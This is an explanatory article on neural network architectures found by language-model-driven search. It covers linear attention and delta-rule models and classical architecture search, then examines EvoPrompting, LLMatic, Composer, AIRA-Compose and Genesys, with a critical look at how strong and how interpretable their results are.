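# Neural architectures discovered by language models: how novel they are and whether people can explain them

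## What is a neural architecture, and how were new ones found before language models?

A neural architecture is a plan, written before training begins, that specifies the operations a neural network performs, their order, and how the output of one feeds into the next. For decades, human researchers wrote these plans, first as equations and then as code, sometimes with the help of a program that tried combinations of known parts. Since 2023, researchers have also built systems in which a language model writes the code for a new architecture, a computer trains and scores the resulting network, and the language model uses the score to write the next design. These systems have now produced many working architectures.

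An architecture leaves most of the numbers blank. It may prescribe, say, that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, without stating any of the four million entries. Those entries are weights. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on example data; afterwards they stay fixed. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of automated architecture design, write the division of labour as one minimisation inside another:

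min_{a ∈ A} L_val(ŵ(a), a), where ŵ(a) = argmin_w L_train(w, a)

The part on the right is ordinary training, which finds the weights ŵ(a) with the smallest error on the training data for a given architecture a. The part on the left is design, which picks the architecture from the permitted set A whose trained network makes the smallest error on data held back from training.

Understanding a network's weights is a different problem from understanding its architecture. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the billions of numbers in a trained network compute. For designs written by language models, the problem is understanding the architecture. An architecture fits on a few pages, and a competent reader can usually follow what each line does. It is much harder to explain why it should train to a better result than a slightly different one.

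### Attention and its cost

The Transformer is the standard architecture for language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feedforward step processes each token separately. Much of the search for new language-model architectures focuses only on the attention step.

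For each token, attention computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values at every position up to t:

o_t = Σ_i a_{t,i} v_i, where a_{t,i} = exp(k_i · q_t) / Σ_j exp(k_j · q_t)

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains that the layer first multiplies the current query with every stored key, which gives one similarity score per token. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which sharpens the scores and makes them add up to one. Finally, the layer averages the stored values, weighted by these scores.

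This works very well, but it takes a lot of memory and computation. The layer must keep a key and a value for every token so far, so its memory use grows with the text. Token number t also needs t comparisons, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text twice as long takes about two million, four times as many. Because of this quadratic growth, practitioners cap the length of text that a Transformer handles at once.

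### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention avoids the quadratic cost by giving up the softmax. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a plain product of (transformed) keys and queries, which makes it possible to regroup the sum. In the simplest version the output is Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_t), and this equals (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_t. The bracket no longer contains the query. The model can therefore keep it as a running total and discard the individual keys and values:

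S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ, o_t = S_t q_t

Here v_t k_tᵀ is a matrix containing the product of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. The running total S is the recurrent state, a memory whose size does not grow with the text, so total computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences.

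*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is, apart from normalisation, mathematically the same as a scheme Schmidhuber had published in the early 1990s. Irie and Gershman similarly trace Mamba, a well-known recurrent model from 2023, to the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. They write that Mamba's core equation is the LSTM's memory cell with simpler gates, and that several groups had proposed close relatives under other names. They complain that the field's lack of naming conventions obscures even obvious relations between models. An unfamiliar name was therefore already weak evidence of a new idea before language models started naming architectures.

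A fixed-size memory can hold only a limited number of associations before they interfere with each other. Reading with a key returns exactly the value stored under it only if all the other stored keys are at right angles to it, and a space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. With keys of 128 entries, the 129th association must interfere with earlier ones, and a single page of text has more tokens than that. A read then returns a blend of several values. The additive update makes this worse because it can only add new values to old ones.

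Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with a correction, the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had introduced in 1960. The model first reads out the value that its memory currently holds under the new key, S_{t-1}k_t. It then moves that stored value part of the way towards the new one. A number β_t between 0 and 1, computed afresh for each token, sets how far:

S_t = S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

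Suppose, for example, that the value is a single number, the key has length one, and the memory already holds 2 under that key. Now the same key arrives with the value 5, and β is 0.5. The additive update stores 2 + 5 = 7, which is neither the old value nor the new one. The delta rule computes the error, 5 − 2 = 3, and adds half of it, so the memory now holds 3.5. If the same pair arrives again, the additive memory rises to 12, while the delta rule's memory moves closer to 5, at 4.25. With β = 1, the delta rule would have replaced the old value with the new one, and with β = 0 it would have changed nothing.

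The correction also shifts the value read out by any other key, in proportion to that key's overlap with this one. If the overlap is 0.6, the value shifts by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. A key at right angles has no overlap, so its value stays the same.

### The models that later searches start from

Four human-designed models serve again and again as baselines, the existing architectures with which researchers compare a candidate.

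DeltaNet is linear attention with the delta rule. It was little used at first because the original training procedure had to process text one token at a time, which left modern chips mostly idle. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rearranged the computation to run in parallel without changing the update rule, then trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

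Mamba2 keeps the additive write and multiplies the whole state at each step by a number α_t between 0 and 1, so old content fades. GLA (gated linear attention) does the same with a separate fading factor for each dimension of the key, as the pseudocode in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) shows. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which combines fading with the delta rule. The table continues the example above, with 2 in memory, 5 arriving, β = 0.5 and a fading factor of 0.9.

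| Model | Update of the recurrent state | Stored value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ | 7 |
| Mamba2 | S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ | 6.8 |
| GLA | S_t = S_{t-1} diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ | 6.8 |
| DeltaNet | S_t = S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | 3.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | 3.4 |

Mamba2 and GLA agree here only because the example has a single key.

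The Gated DeltaNet paper is also a fair example of how people explain an architecture. Yang and colleagues argued that fading clears the memory quickly but indiscriminately, while the delta rule edits precisely but clears slowly. They tested this by having models retrieve one item hidden in a long text. With repetitive filler and about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8% and Mamba2 30.4%, as one would expect if fading had wiped out the item. With real essays as filler and about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6% and Mamba2 56.2%, as one would expect if DeltaNet had failed to clear out the essays. Gated DeltaNet scored above 91% in both settings. On retrieval from real documents, however, its lead over Mamba2 shrank to 30.6 against 29.8, which Yang and colleagues attributed to small models' tendency to produce repetitive text. The explanation therefore holds up on tasks that isolate the mechanism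 but is less informative about ordinary text.

### Gates, routers and short convolutions

The factors α and β are gates. A gate is a multiplier, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes from its input and that controls how much of a signal passes. The designer chooses where to put a gate, and the network learns the weights that compute its value during training. LSTMs had gates in the 1990s, but those gates depended on the previous state as well as the current input, so training had to proceed step by step. The newer models compute gates from the input alone and can process a whole text in parallel.

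A router is a set of gates that divides a signal among parallel paths. A layer might contain one path for neighbouring tokens, one for long-range memory and one that copies the input unchanged. The router might assign them shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one token and very different shares for the next. If the shares must add up to one, increasing one path's share leaves less for the others, but if each path has an independent gate, all the gates can be fully open at once.

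A short convolution is humbler. It replaces each number in a token's representation with a learned weighted sum over that token and a few tokens before it. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, writes the version that spans four tokens as

h′_t = w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t-1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t-2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t-3}

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Mamba, GLA and Gated DeltaNet all contain one, placed just before the recurrent state, and descriptions of those models seldom dwell on it, although Allen-Zhu's experiments suggest that this kind of local mixing does much of the work that designers credited to the more elaborate parts.

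### How researchers score an architecture

Nearly every comparison reports perplexity and benchmark accuracy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Researchers compute it by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then raising e to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in sixteen would have a perplexity of 16. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, for instance about everyday physics or school science, and papers usually average it over several such sets.

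Perplexity and average accuracy can rank architectures differently. For the Gated DeltaNet paper, Yang and colleagues trained several models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of text. Samba, a hybrid of recurrence and attention, had a better perplexity on Wikipedia text than Gated DeltaNet (16.13 against 16.42, where lower is better) but a worse average accuracy (54.00 against 55.32). Their Transformer did worse than Gated DeltaNet on both measures but better at retrieval from real documents (37.0 against 30.6).

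A single test can also change which model has the higher average. In the same paper, Gated DeltaNet beats DeltaNet by about three points on the average of eight accuracy benchmarks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, trained both models at the same size on 15 billion tokens and got the opposite order on the same eight benchmarks, with averages of 55.76 for DeltaNet and 55.09 for Gated DeltaNet. The reversal is due to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, without which Gated DeltaNet has a slightly higher average.

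No known calculation gives these scores from an architecture's equations alone. Xu and colleagues say that the only way to measure quality is to train the network from scratch and run the benchmarks. Liu, An and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own field in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. Training is needed because a design's score depends on its trained weights, which the inner minimisation has to find first.

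Allen-Zhu estimates that one training run with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. Any search that tries hundreds of candidates must therefore train small networks for a short time and hope that the ranking holds for larger networks and longer runs. It may not hold, because Allen-Zhu found that at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic papers, most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared, though some of them showed up clearly in runs ten or twenty times as long.

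### Architecture search before language models

Researchers automated the outer minimisation long before they used language models for it. This automation, called neural architecture search (NAS), goes back to the late 1980s. It became a mainstream topic in 2017, when Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to find networks that competed with hand-designed ones. Their search used 800 graphics processors, for two weeks according to White and colleagues, or three to four weeks according to an earlier survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018).

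Every NAS system has a search space, a search method and a way of evaluating candidates. The search space is the set of architectures the system can propose. One popular space for language modelling consists of small recurrent cells with eight nodes. Each node takes its input from any earlier node and applies one of four simple functions, which allows about 2.6 billion different cells. Spaces for image recognition can contain 10^18 or even 10^35 architectures. All of these architectures are combinations of a few building blocks that people chose. No cell in the eight-node space has a matrix memory or a delta rule.

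The search method determines which candidate to try next. Random search draws one at random. Evolutionary methods keep a population of trained architectures, choose a parent with a high score (its fitness), alter it slightly, train the result, and add it to the population in place of an old or weak member. Reinforcement learning trains a second network to generate promising designs. DARTS, a method from 2018, blends all the candidate operations at each point, adjusts the blend by gradient descent, which also trains the weights, and finally keeps the operation with the largest share of each blend.

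Early systems evaluated candidates by fully training every one, so a search took thousands of processor-days. Later systems reduced this by training for less time, using smaller networks, or sharing weights. With weight sharing, all candidates use one common set of weights, and none is trained separately until the end.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) showed that the choice of search method sometimes matters little. It kept the search spaces of DARTS but replaced the search method with random draws. For language modelling, Li and Talwalkar trained one shared set of weights, used it to score 2,000 random cells, and retrained the best from scratch. After four such trials, they trained the winner in full. It reached a perplexity of 55.5 on a standard corpus of news text, against 55.7 reported for DARTS and 55.9 when they reran DARTS.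 On small images, the random method had an error rate of 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. Earlier papers had reported much weaker results for random search, but one had drawn only a single random architecture and another only eight.

Li and Talwalkar also repeated their own experiment with different random seeds. The second run ended at 56.5, so chance alone changed the result by more than the difference between random search and DARTS. They also found that short training can be misleading. When they trained the winners of four DARTS runs on images, the network that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. None of the twelve NAS papers they examined from leading conferences provided everything needed to reproduce its result exactly.

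Search methods can still be useful. Elsken and colleagues cite a comparison on images in which evolution and reinforcement learning consistently beat random search, with error rates of about 3.5% against 4%. White and colleagues add that random search does badly in large, varied spaces but well in highly engineered ones, where a high fraction of the candidates are good to begin with. The best of a hundred random draws will on average land around the top one per cent, and if nearly all the candidates perform alike, a cleverer method can gain little more. In such cases the good results are mostly due to the people who chose the components that candidates are built from.

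A narrow search space full of proven parts makes the search easy but a truly new architecture unlikely, while a wide space of primitive operations could contain something new but takes far longer to search. Elsken and colleagues thought NAS was unlikely to substantially outperform existing image networks, because designs drawn from a narrow space could not differ fundamentally from what people already had. They also complained that NAS gave "little insights into why specific architectures work well".

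## How did the first systems use a language model to propose architectures?

The first systems kept the evolutionary loop of classical NAS but used a language model for one step, altering a parent design. In each round, the search program puts the code and scores of a few earlier designs into a prompt. The language model continues the prompt by writing the code of a new network. The program trains and scores that network, then picks the best designs so far as examples for the next prompt. After a fixed number of rounds, the search stops and the researchers inspect the highest-scoring designs.

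The search space therefore no longer has to be built from a list of parts that people chose. A language model returns text, and any text is a valid candidate if it runs as a program, accepts the right input and returns an output of the right shape. The program may contain a loop, an unusual normalisation or a layer that nobody thought to list. Searching over random text would be hopeless because almost no random string is a program. A language model trained on a lot of code often writes programs that run, but this training also biases it towards familiar designs.

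Some researchers still restrict the language model to a fixed set of options. One of the search spaces in *CoLLM-NAS* (2026) contains about 10^19 designs. Each design has one of five image sizes, one of three depths for each of five stages, and one of three filter sizes and one of three expansion ratios for each of up to twenty blocks.

### EvoPrompting

Chen, Dohan and So (2023), in *EvoPrompting*, released in February of that year, let the model write Python freely. Their problem statement replaces the permitted set A of classical NAS with a language model π_θ, which gives a probability to every possible string of code c:

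find C = {c_1, …, c_k}, with each c_i sampled from π_θ, that maximises the average of EVAL(c, D)

EVAL(c, D) takes the network that c defines, trains it on the data D, and returns its score. To raise the average score, EvoPrompting both puts better examples in the prompt and adjusts the language model itself.

The language model was a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights and extra training on Python code. Each prompt contained the code of two parent networks, drawn at random from a pool of ten. A comment above each parent's code gave its number of weights and its accuracy on held-out data. The prompt ended with a third comment in the same form, which gave targets for a new network, and the first line of that network's code, which the model had to complete. The program set the target size to 90% of the smaller parent's and the target accuracy to 102% of the more accurate parent's.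 For example, if the smaller parent had 4,800 weights and the more accurate one scored 86.5%, the targets were about 4,300 weights and 88% accuracy. The new network could miss these targets, but code written after such a comment ought to resemble code that would meet them.

Evolutionary algorithms normally have one procedure for mutation, which alters a single parent, and another for crossover, which combines two. EvoPrompting replaces both with a language model that is given two programs and writes a third. The new program may take its layers from one parent and its widths from the other, or may differ from both. Lehman and colleagues had already used a language model to mutate programs in 2022, but they gave it one of three fixed messages describing the change to make. In EvoPrompting, Chen and colleagues left the kind of change open and varied the randomness of the sampling to get a wider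 range of proposals.

They scored each child by a simple product:

fitness = −(validation error) × (number of weights)

The parent above, if it had 4,800 weights and an error of 0.135, would have a fitness of −648. A child that hit the targets would have about −516, which is better because it is closer to zero. Under this formula, halving the size improves fitness exactly as much as halving the error, so a very small network can score well even if it is useless. For example, a network with 100 weights that guesses among ten digits has an error of 0.9 and a fitness of −90, better than either the parent or the child. To prevent this, the program discards every network with an error above 0.5.

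The ten fittest survivors become the next parents. Each design serves as a parent for only one round, and the program then removes it permanently so that no early success can dominate the prompts. Between rounds, the program also tunes the language model with prompt-tuning, a method that needs little compute. It trains only 16 vectors, which are placed in front of every prompt, and leaves the model's 62 billion weights unchanged. In the published algorithm, the training examples are the children from that round that trained properly and passed the error limit but did not become parents.

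A full search took ten rounds of ten prompts, with 16 samples per prompt. That makes 1,600 proposals, counting duplicates and programs that failed to train.

### Small images of digits

The first test was MNIST-1D, a small task in which each handwritten digit is a line of 40 numbers. Chen and colleagues held back 500 of the 4,000 training examples for scoring and trained each candidate for 8,000 steps on one graphics processor. They started the search from four human designs, three by the data set's creator and a larger one of their own.

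They compared the full method with three cut-down versions. One drew every prompt from the original four designs and never evolved, one evolved without tuning the model, and one tuned the model but picked parent designs at random. All three did worse than the full method. With random parents, the best fitness stopped improving after about 200 proposals, and the final networks were no better than those from the version that never evolved. Choosing good parent designs therefore mattered a great deal, and tuning could not make up for bad ones. The version without tuning kept improving for much longer but still ended below the full method.

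Many of the full method's twenty best networks were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the cut-down versions and still made fewer errors on the test set. The smaller size was expected because the formula rewarded it directly, but the lower error was a further gain. The winning designs were convolutional networks, an old and standard design for processing images. They were narrower and deeper than the early candidates, took smaller steps across the input, and had no dense layers, which connect every input to every output. An engineer would recognise these changes as ordinary tuning. Chen and colleagues noted that PaLM's training data might have included many convolutional networks, and turned to a less familiar task.

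### Networks that imitate algorithms

The CLRS benchmark has 30 tasks, each a textbook algorithm such as quicksort or a shortest-path search. The network receives the problem as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and has to reproduce the algorithm's steps. The test uses problems outside the range of the training examples, so memorised patterns help little.

The strongest human design at the time was the Triplet-GMPNN, which Ibarz and colleagues had published in 2022. One part of it looks at nodes in threes. Write z_i for the vector that describes node i. In simplified form, the message for a pair of nodes j and k is

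m_jk = W max_i [ A z_i + B z_j + C z_k + edge terms + graph term ]

where A, B, C and W are learned matrices and the maximum runs over every third node i, separately for each entry of the vector. A shortest-path algorithm does something similar when it checks whether the route from j to k gets shorter by way of i.

Chen and colleagues let the language model rewrite only this function. They started it from nine human-written versions, each with a small change to the original. They ran the search on three of the 30 tasks, where their preliminary tests had shown the most room for improvement, then tested five of the resulting designs on all 30.

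One of the five, Div2Mean, computes

m_jk = W mean_i [ ½(A z_i + B z_j + C z_k) + edge terms ]

It halves the node terms in the human formula, replaces the maximum with an average, and drops the graph term. Training can cancel the halving by doubling A, B and C, which are learned, so the halving affects only where training starts and how quickly it proceeds. The other two changes closely resemble ones in the starting set, where one human version used a sum instead of the maximum (an average is a sum divided by the number of nodes) and another left out the graph term.

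Using the average is a one-word edit, but it stops the function from responding to any particular combination of three nodes. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so A z_i becomes a single vector that is the same for every pair, and the edge terms separate in the same way. One could therefore compute the function's output without forming the triplets. It still scored 68.1% on depth-first search, compared with 46.8% for the Triplet-GMPNN.

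ConcatRep is just as close to its ancestors. One of the nine human versions passed each input x through a plain matrix P and through a small two-layer network F, and multiplied the results:

human version: r(x) = P x ⊙ F(x)

ConcatRep: r(x) = [ P x ; F(x) ]

ConcatRep places the two results side by side instead. It also makes the inner layer of F half as wide and ends with a plain matrix, whereas the human version applied r once more. The rest of the function is the same. These edits fit on three or four lines of code, and a student could make them in a few minutes. But it was far from obvious in advance which of the many possible small edits would help.

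Chen and colleagues reported that the new designs beat the human-designed Triplet-GMPNN on 21 of the 30 tasks. They gave both the figure that Ibarz and colleagues had published for the Triplet-GMPNN and one from their own run of it, and the comparison depends on which figure is used.

| Task | Best new design | Its accuracy | Triplet-GMPNN, new run | Triplet-GMPNN, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
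| Heapsort | ConcatRep | 69.90% | 19.45% | 31.04% |
| Depth-first search | Div2Mean | 68.14% | 46.78% | 47.79% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | ConcatRep | 61.43% | 48.95% | 48.52% |
| Bubble sort | ConcatRep | 88.87% | 83.20% | 67.68% |
| Quicksort | Div2Mean | 85.23% | 84.71% | 64.64% |
| Articulation points | QuadNodeMinMax | 93.46% | 91.40% | 88.32% |
| Quickselect | QuadNodeMinMax | 0.79% | 0.13% | 0.47% |
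| Strongly connected components | none beat the baseline | 41.86% | 43.71% | 43.43% |

For quicksort, the main results show a gain of more than 20 points over the published figure, but the gain is half a point over the new run, which used the same training setup as the new designs. Quickselect counts as a win although every model failed at it almost completely. In 12 of the 21 wins, the reported margins of variation for the new design and the new run overlap.

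The count of 21 is also weak evidence on its own. For each task, the best of five new designs is compared with two results for one old design, and it wins only if it beats both. If all seven results were equally good and differed only by luck, and the best of the five was picked by these same test scores, a new design would win five times in seven, or on about 21 of the 30 tasks. Luck of that kind cannot explain the large gains on heapsort, depth-first search and Floyd–Warshall, where the new designs beat both old results by more than 12 points. The search did find better designs for those three tasks, but the evidence is weak for most of the others.

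The freedom to write code seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues tried EvoPrompting on NATS-Bench, a standard test for NAS methods, the model could only choose five layer widths, written as a string of numbers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 93.11% accuracy, against 93.03% for random search and 93.22% for a conventional evolutionary method. On the hardest of the three image sets it fell slightly below random search, at 45.15% against 45.42%. Chen and colleagues said this test handicapped their method because the model could not use its knowledge of code. The result also fits what Li and Talwalkar had found with random search. Chen and colleagues did not run any conventional method on MNIST-1D or CLRS, saying they would have had to design its search space themselves. Their experiments therefore do not separate the language model's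 contribution from what an older evolutionary search would have found from the same starting designs.

### LLMatic and the two archives

A search that always breeds from the top ten can end up with ten near-copies of one design. A family of methods called quality-diversity search prevents this. The designer first chooses a few features that describe a solution but don't measure its quality, and divides the range of those features into cells. The search keeps the best solution found so far in each cell, so a new solution competes only with the one already in its cell. Suppose the search has kept a wide, shallow network with 70% accuracy and a narrow, deep one with 60%. A new narrow, deep network with 62% replaces the 60% one, even though it is less accurate than the wide network. A search that kept only the top scorers might have discarded it immediately, but here it remains a possible parent,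 and its descendants may become more accurate than the wide networks.

Chen and colleagues had considered this approach but rejected it because someone would have to choose the features by hand, which they thought too difficult for the space of all neural networks. *LLMatic* (2023), which appeared three months later, took this approach with two simple features, which were the ratio of a network's width to its depth and the amount of computation it needs.

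LLMatic applies the same idea to its own prompts. A second archive holds written instructions, such as to add or remove a layer, each with a setting for how randomly the language model should sample. To make a candidate, the program usually takes a network from the first archive and an instruction from the second, and the language model writes the altered network. The program then rates the instructions by how well the resulting networks turn out. The search therefore identifies both which networks are worth altering and which instructions tend to produce useful alterations. In EvoPrompting, the instruction was always to improve on the parent networks shown by a fixed amount.

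LLMatic used CodeGen-6.1B, an open model about a tenth the size of the PaLM model in EvoPrompting, to write its networks. It started from a very simple network and evaluated 2,000 candidates on CIFAR-10. LLMatic reports the accuracies of this open-ended search only as plotted curves, which makes them hard to compare with other work. Its comparison between versions of the method is more useful, and shows that removing any part made the results worse. The versions that kept only the network archive, or only the mutation of single networks, came closest to the full method. The version with only the prompt archive did much worse, and the one that could only cross two networks did worst. Keeping a varied stock of networks seems to have helped more than keeping varied prompts.

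LLMatic also reached competitive accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, but this benchmark is a weak test of such a search. The model could no longer write arbitrary designs and could only choose one of five operations for each of six connections. That allows only 5^6 = 15,625 designs, all of which the benchmark's makers had trained in advance. Two thousand different designs drawn at random would cover about an eighth of the space, and the best of them would on average rank about eighth overall, so almost any method could get good results at that budget.

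Both teams found that simply asking a 2023 language model for a better network did not work well. The improvement came from the loop around the model, which trained each proposal and selected among them.

### How readable the designs were

These early designs are easy to read. One sentence is enough to describe the best MNIST-1D networks, and each of the graph functions is a dozen to thirty lines of ordinary Python. But a person can read the code without knowing what it computes, as the design called QuadNodeMinMax shows.

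Chen and colleagues describe it as using groups of four nodes instead of three, and as subtracting the minimum over the group from the maximum. In their published code, there are indeed four learned matrices. The fourth, D, however, acts on a node that is already in the triplet, so no fourth node enters:

m_jk = max_i [ A z_i + B z_j + C z_k + D z_j ] − min_i [ A z_i + B z_j + C z_k + D z_j ]

The maximum and the minimum both run over i. The last three terms in each bracket do not depend on i, so they add the same amount to both, and the subtraction removes them. If A z_i takes the values 1, 4 and 6 in some entry and the other terms add up to 10, the maximum is 16 and the minimum 11. The difference is 5, which is just 6 − 1. What remains is

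m_jk = max_i (A z_i) − min_i (A z_i)

Neither j nor k appears on the right side, so every pair of nodes gets the same message, a measure of how widely one set of learned features varies across the whole graph. Three of the four matrices have no effect on the output, and the function does not use the edges. The network can work at all because other parts of it still pass messages along the edges.

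So the name and the description are both wrong about the design, although the code is short, public and easy to follow. The mistake is understandable, because the code looks like a richer version of the human function and it scored well. On articulation points, where the task is to find nodes whose removal would split the graph, it scored two points higher than the new run of the Triplet-GMPNN, a lead within the reported margins of error. Crediting that score to groups of four nodes would have been wrong, and nobody could have detected the error from accuracy figures. A few lines of algebra are enough to work out what the function computes, but not why a summary of the whole graph does as well on this task as comparing nodes in threes. Chen and colleagues ran no experiment that would separate the possible reasons.

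## How do agents search for the architecture of a language model?

To test a language-model architecture, a system has to pretrain it, training it to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text. The compute for a run grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so doubling both quadruples the compute. Searches therefore have to rely on rankings of small models.

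In *Composer*, Acun, Sinha and colleagues (2025) checked how well such rankings carry over to large models. To find designs for models with a billion weights, they first shrank the model and data together, to 4 million weights and 98.6 million tokens of web text, following a standard rule for how much text a model of a given size should read. The resulting design, rebuilt with a billion weights, only slightly beat Llama 3.2, Meta's conventional Transformer, and its lead shrank with longer training. Keeping the model large and cutting only the data gave better designs but took more than 25 days of processor time.

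Changing the task to small artificial puzzles worked best. The puzzles, such as recalling which symbol followed a given symbol earlier in a string, came from *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024). Searching with them took less than an eighth as much computation as searching with the large model, and the resulting designs consistently beat Llama 3.2 at a billion weights. Acun and colleagues suspect that the puzzles work because their vocabulary is small enough for a tiny model to learn, while the skills they test also matter in large models. Papernotes' *Composer*, a summary on a third-party site, gives a rank correlation of 0.97 between the small search and the billion-weight models. Even with a correlation that high, the small search can misrank the top few designs, which are the ones a search has to tell apart.

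Systems that search under these constraints write their designs in different forms, from a string of known blocks to an entire training program. The form determines what counts as a single change, and therefore what a person can later isolate and test.

### Sequences of known blocks

Composer writes a design as a string with one letter per layer, using A for an attention layer and M for a feedforward layer (also called an MLP). Llama 3.2 alternates the two, so its string begins AMAMAM. There are 2^32 possible strings of 32 layers, more than four billion, so Composer searches strings of 6 or 16 layers and enlarges the result.

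Composer searches with Bayesian optimisation rather than a language model. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts the score of every untried string of layers and how uncertain each prediction is, then trains a string that looks either promising or informative. This is unnecessary for the shortest strings, since six layers of two kinds allow only 64 designs and a program could try them all.

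Composer chooses each layer of its final design by majority vote among the top-scoring designs, rather than returning the single best one. Suppose the three best three-layer designs were AMM, MAM and MMA, where A is an attention layer. M wins at each position by two votes to one, so the result is MMM, which has no attention although every top design had some. The example is extreme, but it shows that the final design may be one that the search never trained. Acun and colleagues found that voting gave better large models than picking the single best design, probably because it averages out luck in the small runs.

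Composer then enlarges the design by stretching it, which lengthens each run of identical layers, or by stacking it, which repeats the whole string. For example, doubling AMM gives AAMMMM by stretching and AMMAMM by stacking.

The best designs had two feedforward layers for every attention layer. Only attention layers store keys and values, so this ratio also reduced the memory needed for them by a factor of 1.69 on average. The size of the accuracy gain is less certain. The first version of the paper reported average gains over Llama 3.2 of 1.1 to 3.1% and a reduction in validation loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.05 to 0.08. The conference version, *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), reported average gains of 2 to 2.1% and a reduction in loss of 0.03.

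In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to arrange blocks. Three of the eight researchers had also worked on Composer. Their system, AIRA-Compose, used 11 agents with a time limit of 24 hours. Each agent is a program in which a language model decides what to try next and sees the outcome. The agents tested models with a few million weights, and the best arrangements were then scaled up to 350 million, one billion and three billion weights. This produced 14 architectures in two families: AIRAformers, built from Transformer parts, and AIRAhybrids, which also contain Mamba blocks.

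At one billion weights, these designs consistently beat both Llama 3.2 and the designs Composer found. AIRAformer-D improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4% and AIRAhybrid-D by 3.8%. Composer's gain over Llama 3.2 was 2 to 2.1%, so if the two papers measured accuracy in the same way, the agents' advantage over Bayesian optimisation looks small for pure Transformers. The hybrid's larger gain may come as much from its Mamba blocks as from where the agents placed them.

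Pepe and colleagues also compared how fast the models improve as training grows. AIRAformer-C scaled 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best Transformer. If both percentages use the same measure, Composer's best Transformer scales about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2 (1.54 / 1.71 ≈ 0.90), and its lead could disappear in a large enough run. Among the hybrids, AIRAhybrid-C scaled 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a human-designed mixture of Mamba and attention, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid.

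Anyone who knows the blocks can quickly understand a design of this kind, but it cannot contain a new mechanism because the agents can only reorder blocks that people have already invented.

### Trees of code units

Genesys lets a language model write new mechanisms, but only one part at a time. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a design as a block of code that the finished model repeats many times, and divides the block into a tree of units. In a Transformer, the block at the root has an attention unit and a feedforward unit below it, and these can have smaller units below them. Cheng and colleagues call this tree a generalized autoregressive unit tree. "Autoregressive" means that the output at each token may depend only on that token and earlier ones.

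Every unit has the same type:

(X, Z) → (X, Z)

X is the sequence of token vectors, and Z holds any other information that units pass to each other. Every unit's input and output have the same form, so any unit can replace another. Cheng and colleagues prove that any program composed of such functions can be split into a tree of this kind, so in principle the format can represent any language model.

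The search starts from five human designs: GPT and four alternatives to the standard Transformer (Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV and TTT). In 75% of cases the system mutates a design by replacing one unit, in 20% it crosses two designs by combining their units, and in 5% it writes a block from scratch. One published mutation replaces RWKV's feedforward unit with a new unit named SpectralAdaptiveRWKV6Attention, and one published crossover combines units from Mamba2 and GPT.

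Designer agents produce the changes in two stages. First, a proposer reads the parent design, its test results and related papers, drawing on a library of 297 papers on language models, and writes a research proposal. A reviewer scores the proposal and compares it with earlier ones for novelty, and the proposer revises it until the score is high enough. In the second stage, a planner picks a unit to write and a coder writes it. An ordinary program then checks that the code runs, can be trained and doesn't use later tokens. Another language model, the observer, rates the code's quality, its novelty and how well it follows the proposal. If the unit fails either check, the system discards it and tries again, keeping the units it has already accepted.

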